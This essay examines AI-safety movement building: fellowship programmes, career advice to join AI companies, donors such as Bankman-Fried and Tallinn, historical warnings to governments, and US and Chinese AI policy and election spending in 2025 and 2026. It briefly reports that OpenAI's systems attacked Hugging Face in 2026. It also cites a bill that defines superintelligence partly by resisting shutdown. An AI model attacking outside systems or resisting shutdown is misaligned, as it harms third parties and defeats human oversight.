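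A director of MATS called an independent assessment desirable but doubted that choosing fellows at random would be worth it. His reasons were that he expects AGI within a few years, that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which would not change anyone's fellowship.

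MATS has better evidence than most programmes for some individual cases. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says his organisation would not exist without MATS. Comparing borderline applicants would also miss the rare fellow who achieves more than the rest of a cohort combined. But the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. Coefficient Giving has assessed MATS in detail, according to the same director, but has not published the assessments.

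### Advice to work at AI companies

Critics of field-building object most to organisations that knowingly send people to AI companies. 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice and runs a well-known job board, has been at the centre of this dispute for years. Its staff have argued that some readers should join these companies even in roles unrelated to safety, because they would learn a lot and make useful contacts.

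After several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024, 80,000 Hours restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. A staff member has since said it does not post capabilities roles at any frontier company. 80,000 Hours says that by listing a job it endorses the role, not the organisation. When it knows the employer and the type of job, it normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy, which is hardly enough time to learn what the job will involve a year later.

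80,000 Hours now sends a larger share of its audience towards AI. In July 2026, its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would drop mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept junior jobs in those areas, partly in the hope that people would build skills there and later work on AI. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on roles relevant to AI.

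80,000 Hours sets out its advice most fully in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024). It recommends considering jobs in safety research, security and the design of company safety policies. It warns that most other jobs, including sales and human resources, mainly speed up the company's progress, and advises readers to avoid them unless they strongly trust the company's leaders.

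Defenders of working inside these companies say that insiders can study the strongest models before release and use far more computing power than a university could offer. Companies also copy one another. After Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 that tied safety measures to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar ones within about a year. Defenders also argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at these companies, the jobs will go to people who don't.

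Critics reply that each company gains a capable employee and a better reputation, and that its safety teams may have little say in what it builds. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that studied how to control superintelligent AI. The team's leaders left in 2024, reportedly after failing to get that computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

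80,000 Hours thinks the common excuse for taking such a job, that somebody else would do it anyway, is weak because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. One adviser it quotes pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. But far fewer people work on the largest models. If 300 people do the work that matters most, one more adds 1/300, or twenty times as much.

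Sincere recruits can also change after they arrive. Friends and colleagues may gradually persuade them that the danger is smaller than they thought, whether through good arguments or just because the recruits like their company. Leaving can also be expensive if they have "golden handcuffs", shares they keep only if they stay. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

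It advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to resign. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down what would make him quit, such as a severe violation of its safety policy, and resolved not to count his pay as a reason to stay. After Anthropic rewrote that policy, another forum user asked him what would count as a violation if the rewrite did not. Writing down the conditions in advance is a good idea, but he still has to decide whether the company has met them, after several years among people who think it hasn't.

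The case for working inside an AI company is strongest for jobs that nobody can do from outside, such as testing an unreleased model or preventing its theft, and much weaker for general engineering. Government institutes and charities such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also hire safety researchers, though they usually pay less.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

Career advice also produced the field's most notorious donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2012, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who suggested that he could do a great deal of good by getting rich and giving the money away. Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and 80,000 Hours presented him as a success.

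In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year to protect humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and several other causes. In November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and found that the exchange could not repay them, because Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had been using the money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably fail to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

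The collapse of FTX hurt organisations that had never taken its money as well as those that had. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks and set a higher standard for them when it resumed. Groups that had received FTX money faced claims from the bankruptcy estate. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, and the Alignment Research Center volunteered to return $1.25 million. Nobody knows how many donors, officials or recruits stayed away because they associated the cause with a fraud.

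Bankman-Fried had also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in April 2022. His companies contributed about $500 million, roughly three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes by September. The shares carried no votes, so he gained no formal power to make Anthropic more careful. He invested more than six months before ChatGPT's release, when such a sum was harder to raise than it later became, so the money may have helped Anthropic grow sooner. In 2024 FTX's estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors.

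It isn't clear that Bankman-Fried was an opportunist, meaning someone who only pretends to share a cause's aims. Days after the collapse he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, but he later said he had been referring to the things companies do to look good, not to his own giving. Whether he was sincere made little difference to his grantees, because a donor who steals from his customers does a charity as much damage either way.

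### Tallinn's defence of investing in AI

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, joined the cause after hearing Yudkowsky's warning about AI. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he was sceptical until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in San Francisco in March 2009. He also met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. When Anthropic launched in 2021 with $124 million, the newsletter Thoughts in Between named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the company's investors. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

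Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He says well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. His investments do best if AI advances quickly, so he would have the most to give away when safety research most needs money.

Suppose a donor who wants to fund AI safety has $1 million and thinks AI is equally likely to stall or advance rapidly. Shares in an AI company would be worth nothing if AI stalls and $10 million if it advances rapidly, while an ordinary fund would be worth $1.5 million either way. The donor should prefer the shares, because if AI advances rapidly, the donor will need $10 million and $1.5 million would do little. This reasoning depends on the share purchase not making rapid progress more likely.

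Tallinn admits that his name may have helped Anthropic attract its first recruits. He also worried that investing would signal approval, and discussed this with Yudkowsky and Soares. Another writer on AI risk turned down the chance to invest, partly for the same reason and partly because he didn't want to become biased in Anthropic's favour. Tallinn says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused, but accepts that a difference may still emerge. By April 2023 he was less satisfied with the whole approach, and Semafor reported that he thought he had failed.

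The policy also depends on being able to sell assets. In one period, Tallinn gave less than his grant advisers had wanted to spend, and he cited cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of turning his assets into cash as reasons.

Sharing a company's worries also doesn't give an investor control over it. One critic of Anthropic says that Moskovitz believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the critic asked Anthropic employees about this, some said it had never been an explicit commitment. This is a second-hand account of informal conversations, but if it is right, a major investor was relying on a promise that the company did not think it had made.

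### Screening recruits and donors

Nobody appears to have tested whether the field's screening keeps out people with the wrong aims. Selection scores are an imprecise measure of skill, and applicants can easily learn what to say about their motives. Rules about conduct are easier to check. A programme could decline to pay for work that a mentor's employer will keep secret and use to build its next product. It could also publish how many of its graduates join capabilities teams each year, or offer grants to people who would otherwise take a company job for the income.

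Ordinary financial checks might not have exposed Bankman-Fried, who also fooled professional investors. But TIME reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned MacAskill and other leaders about his conduct from 2018 onwards, years before the exchange failed. Lawyers hired by Effective Ventures later found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Both reports could be right, since colleagues may have thought him dishonest and careless with accounts without knowing he would take customers' deposits.

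It was also awkward for anyone at Effective Ventures to act on doubts, because two of its trustees worked for or advised the Future Fund. Charities could ask someone with no stake in a donation to hear complaints about the donor. They could also limit the damage from an undetected fraud by not depending on one donor for most of their budget and by waiting for the money before hiring people.

Disclosure is more common than such limits. But Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's family ties and still made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. The career review by 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do, with a note disclosing his ties to Anthropic and to 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Readers can take these ties into account, but they can't know what the review would have said if its funders had no connection with an AI company.

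These conflicts will probably grow. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* lists MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours among the projects that a single team at Coefficient Giving has funded. A commenter on that post expects much more money for AI safety very soon from people who have grown rich at Anthropic. Anthropic's business is legal, which limits the comparison with FTX. But charities that rely on these donors would lose income if Anthropic's shares fell, and some of them exist to judge whether Anthropic is safe.

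## Whether warned governments restrain AI or race to build it

A government that believes a warning about AI can do far more than a founder or a donor. It can forbid a line of research or fund it on a scale few companies could match. Landau-Taylor expects the United States to fund it, because he thinks the country has responded that way to every powerful new technology for a century. But American presidents have not always responded that way when scientists warned them about dangerous discoveries.

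### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard and other émigré physicists drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. The letter said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and recommended that the government help speed up the experiments.

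Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which gave the physicists $6,000. Little else happened until 1941, when British scientists calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Roosevelt then approved a serious effort, and the Manhattan Project began in 1942 and cost about $2 billion. The letter may have brought the American bomb forward somewhat, but the British calculation and the war probably did more.

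The letter is also a poor test of Landau-Taylor's prediction, because Szilard and Einstein asked for research and got it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, by contrast, asked for restraint. In 1944 he met Winston Churchill and Roosevelt separately, warned them that a secret bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union, and urged them to tell Moscow about the project before using the bomb. The two leaders ignored his warning, and that September they agreed to keep the secret and to have someone look into Bohr's activities. His warning did not make anyone build faster, since the Americans were already building as fast as they could.

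The project also outlasted the reason for it. Germany had given up any serious attempt at a wartime bomb by 1942, and Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned of it, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. A government that starts a crash programme because it fears a rival may not stop when the rival drops out.

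Keeping quiet could also attract attention. Szilard had persuaded American physicists to withhold papers on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly took the silence as a sign that the idea was valuable and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Stalin's spies were already reporting on the Allied work.

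Szilard gave a different sort of warning in February 1950, when he described on the radio a bomb encased in cobalt whose fallout might kill everyone on Earth. He wanted to show how far nuclear technology had come, not to propose building the weapon. The broadcast looks like a clear attention hazard, since few officials were probably thinking about cobalt. Some later accounts claim that the US Air Force asked for such bombs, but the evidence is thin, and no country appears to have deployed one.

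### Biological weapons and recombinant DNA

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended an American programme that had begun during the Second World War. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had spent years telling officials, including Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, that the programme endangered the United States. He argued that germ weapons were cheap, so by perfecting them America would show poorer countries how to kill on the scale of a nuclear power.

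Nixon had other reasons to agree. He already had nuclear weapons, many officers doubted that germs would be reliable in battle, and the public was angry about an army nerve agent that had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah the year before. Still, an adviser told the government that a technology could become very powerful and the government gave it up, so Landau-Taylor's generalisation is too strong.

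The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its officials reportedly assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet deception did little harm to the United States because Nixon had given up a weapon he did not need. A president who gave up a decisive weapon on the same terms could lose a great deal.

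The scientists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 were worried about accidents in their own laboratories, not about an enemy programme. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February, and the National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into rules that applied to researchers with federal grants from 1976.

The publicity alarmed some of the scientists who had started it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, and James Watson, who had signed the original call for a pause, later regretted it. At Asilomar the wrong kind of attention would have been the kind that led to too much regulation. But Congress passed none of the bills, and the Institutes relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

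### Why the responses differed

In 1939 the physicists feared that Hitler might get the bomb first, and they expected any bomb they built to be used on the enemy. In 1975, by contrast, the researchers themselves would have been the first to catch an engineered disease. Money mattered too, because hardly anyone had yet profited from recombinant DNA. A pause of a few months therefore did little harm to careers and almost none to companies.

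AI has the features that made restraint on the atomic bomb hard in 1939. It has obvious military uses, China is a feared rival, and the industry is worth trillions of dollars. The only important way AI resembles recombinant DNA is that its builders would be among the victims if they lost control of it. Officials who overlook this are likely to race to build AI, as governments did with the bomb.

### The letters of 2023

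In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. No government imposed a moratorium. In May, several hundred experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no specific action.

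Governments responded that year, mostly with modest precautions. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he had seen the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and soon announced the Bletchley Park summit. In July seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release. In October Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. At Bletchley in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models.

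In 2023, warnings about extinction got more publicity than ever before, and neither Washington nor London responded with a military crash programme. But it is hard to say how much of the governments' response was due to the letters. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter, and strengthened the part covering general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. One of Biden's aides told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. The link between the warnings and government policy is clearest in Britain, because Sunak referred to the statement himself.

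The pause letter also angered researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Bristow and colleagues argue that these researchers and the people worried about extinction support many of the same rules, and that treating the two groups as opposing camps could make AI as partisan a subject as climate change or Covid-19. People trust a claim more readily when it comes from someone they would expect to reject it, and there are fewer such people if views on AI follow party or professional circle.

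### The turn to racing

American officials were competing with China over AI well before the 2023 letters. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best Go players, China announced it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

People worried about extinction contributed to this rivalry. Landau-Taylor says that some of them support strong export controls to keep Western countries ahead, while others want conciliation and a treaty. The best-known convert to racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner, came from inside the field, having worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. In June 2024 he published a series of essays arguing that superintelligence was close, that China must not get it first, and that the US government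 would end up running its own project. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner had been paid to work on the danger and plainly understood it, but he still concluded that America had to win. It is less certain that he persuaded the commission, because its job was to focus on threats from China and it had many other reasons for its recommendation.

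Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. In November Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and data for AI research, and the order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

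These events only partly fit Landau-Taylor's prediction. The loudest warnings came under Biden, but the strongest race language came under his successor, who had won an election promising to repeal Biden's rules. The delay could be explained if officials need a year or two to absorb an idea. But in the same months as the race language, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-priced model that rivalled American ones, and AI companies were asking for land, electricity and fewer rules. Either development would have encouraged talk of a race even without warnings of extinction.

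### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the US government was partly restraining AI and partly racing to build it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese statement still called it AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A few days later the heads of leading technology companies signed a promise to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding".

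On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group has 120 days to review AI's risks and existing laws, and that its charter also warns against overregulation. The group will consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also told it to make sure America continues to lead.

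Clayton had already rejected a pause. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), he says that "the risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while coming first would help the government deal with them. His argument frames AI almost purely as a competition and assumes that the winner could control what it had built.

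The talks with China continued. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

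These are real steps, and the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But neither government has agreed to build anything more slowly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An economist quoted in the article thinks a scandal about Nvidia's chips has since made talks on AI safety less likely, because Beijing doesn't know who to talk to in Washington.

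Congress had moved further towards restraint than the White House, at least on paper. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency could oversee it.

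Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties then formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on them. The caucus members also say they want to preserve American leadership. Any bill Congress passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to override his veto.

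States have passed AI laws, though federal officials have tried to stop them. California enacted safety rules for the most powerful models in September 2025, and New York did the same that December. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House used that word for the bill and it died in the state senate, but Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He told a December panel that he would bring the bill back, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

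Europe has regulated AI but wavered over how quickly to do so. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, including extra tests for the most powerful models. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, after companies and several governments complained that the law would hold Europe back.

### Whether this amounts to a national project

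*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI, gives a stricter standard for judging the prediction. In its US National Project scenario, the government itself races to build advanced AI and tries to control AI development everywhere. In its Light-Touch scenario, private companies build advanced AI with little government interference. American policy in late 2026 is much closer to Light-Touch, even with a task force that Trump modelled on his Space Force. Landau-Taylor's central prediction, that the government would take over the research for military purposes, has not come true so far.

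Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as "high" in both scenarios. They think a national project would carry less risk of misuse, because the government could keep the technology from spreading, but more risk of war and lasting dictatorship. So even by MIRI's own ratings, a warning that pushed the government into a national project would not clearly have made extinction more likely. It would have done harm mainly if it had prevented the international halt that Barnett and Scher prefer.

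They address their agenda partly to American national security officials, the people Karnofsky most feared would hear only that AI is powerful. They do so because a halt needs governments that can monitor chips and data centres. This is a gamble, since an official who knows how to monitor a rival's data centres can use that knowledge to stay ahead of the rival.

### Separating the causes

If belief in AI's supreme importance were driving American policy, the government should have refused to sell China chips that would help it catch up. Instead, in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, including 150,000 for one company that is now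 on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. None of the approved chips had shipped by then.

The administration would hardly have done this if it were convinced that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. Commercial interests seem to have outweighed both caution and rivalry. The department tightened the rules in November in response to a spy scandal, not to warnings about AI. American officials reportedly suspected a woman close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence.

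The incidents of 2026 probably worried politicians more than any essay did. AFP reported in the Khaleej Times that lawmakers were under pressure from voters who feared for their jobs, and that these concerns grew after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face in July. But the FRONTIER Act dates from June, before that attack, and Fiefia's bill was dead by then.

Very little of voters' concern about AI and data centres can be due to Yudkowsky. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. But people vote against a data centre mostly because of electricity prices, water and noise.

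His influence is easier to see in the bills' wording. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research and keep running when people try to shut it down. People worried about extinction had been writing about both abilities for two decades, but almost no data centre protesters were asking about them. Yudkowsky and Soares had met Sanders that February, seven months before he introduced the bill. Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres, but the meeting may well have affected which danger he wrote into the bill.

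Incidents and warnings also help each other. An official who had never heard that an AI might resist control could have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary computer crime, and officials who had heard the warning for years might have kept ignoring it without an example. It is therefore hard to tell how much each contributed to a government's response, and a government that responds only to incidents will always respond late.

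### How messages about a race change opinion

The most relevant experiment took place in June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), surveyed 2,000 American adults and told all of them that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a randomly chosen short article. One version quoted an official who wanted America to stay ahead, another gave Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to war, and a third gave Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for everyone's good.

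People who read no article weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China. They did not see the two as alternatives, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated. Reading Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other two articles, including the one in favour of racing, had little effect.

These results are mildly good news for people who give warnings. A message about the danger of a race made people less keen on racing, and a nationalist message did not make them keener, perhaps because the introduction had already told everyone that a race was under way. Since even the people who read no article saw that introduction, the study can't show what they would have thought if nobody had raised the subject. It also didn't test the warning at issue here, that AI might escape everyone's control.

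The 2026 polls described earlier suggest that many voters still hold both views, so a president can find public support for either policy. This evidence doesn't show how the generals and treasury officials who would start a race respond. Clayton received daily intelligence briefings on China, so a single article from Elon Musk would presumably have moved him less than it moved a respondent in 2018.

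### The organised opposition

Warnings about AI also attracted active opponents. Effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that began in 2022, holds that people should develop technology as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism, which it opposes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave similar views a wider audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics".

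The money that came later mattered more than the movement's internet jokes. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political network that favours light federal rules. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had heard much the same warnings, yet some of them funded opposing sides in the elections.

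When that report appeared, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress supported by Leading the Future had won, as had ten of the 17 supported by Public First. These figures are weak evidence of which group was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him.

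The industry's spending was less successful in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and their candidate lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the committees had by then begun to change their tactics because voters in both parties disliked AI.

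### Whether warnings serve incumbents

Opponents often say that the big AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because they want rules that would keep out competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Rules like this have kept out competitors in other industries. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

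But most of the recent proposals exempt small companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act both start at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach, and that Fiefia put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The incumbents also haven't consistently supported the regulation they supposedly want. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's first safety bill the following year, and its president now helps fund the campaign for lighter rules.

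The charge is stronger against rules on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A law that made developers responsible for every later use of a model would favor companies that keep their models private, whether or not they asked for it. People can sincerely fear something and also profit from that fear, so legislators would do better to check who gains from a clause than to guess at motives.

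### Whether outreach provoked the opposition

NDTV Profit reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, spent $166 million on the same elections, more than both AI networks together. Nobody campaigns against bitcoin by claiming it will cause human extinction, so rules that threaten profits are evidently enough to produce a well-funded opposition.

The dispute over state laws supports the same conclusion. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says the committees differ mainly over whether Congress should replace state rules with a single national system. Those rules cover much more than extinction. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with algorithmic discrimination in matters such as jobs and loans, but the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends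 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

Outreach did affect when the opposition organised and whom it attacked. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and its political arm co-sponsored California's first safety bill in 2024. Andreessen's firm fought the bill, the governor vetoed it, and the investors started their own network within a year. Bores became their main target because of a law about catastrophic risks. If nobody had warned about such risks, the industry would probably have organised later, over bias, copyright or children's safety.

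Warning governments also hasn't clearly left safety advocates worse off than silence would have. Their opponents have spent a year trying to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the federal FRONTIER Act, now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that the governor vetoed, will join the House in January.

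The victory itself could do more lasting damage. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won by campaigning against technology billionaires, most of whom had given to Republicans. If caution about AI becomes a Democratic position, a Republican president will find it easier to dismiss, and legislators like Fiefia will find it harder to keep arguing for it.
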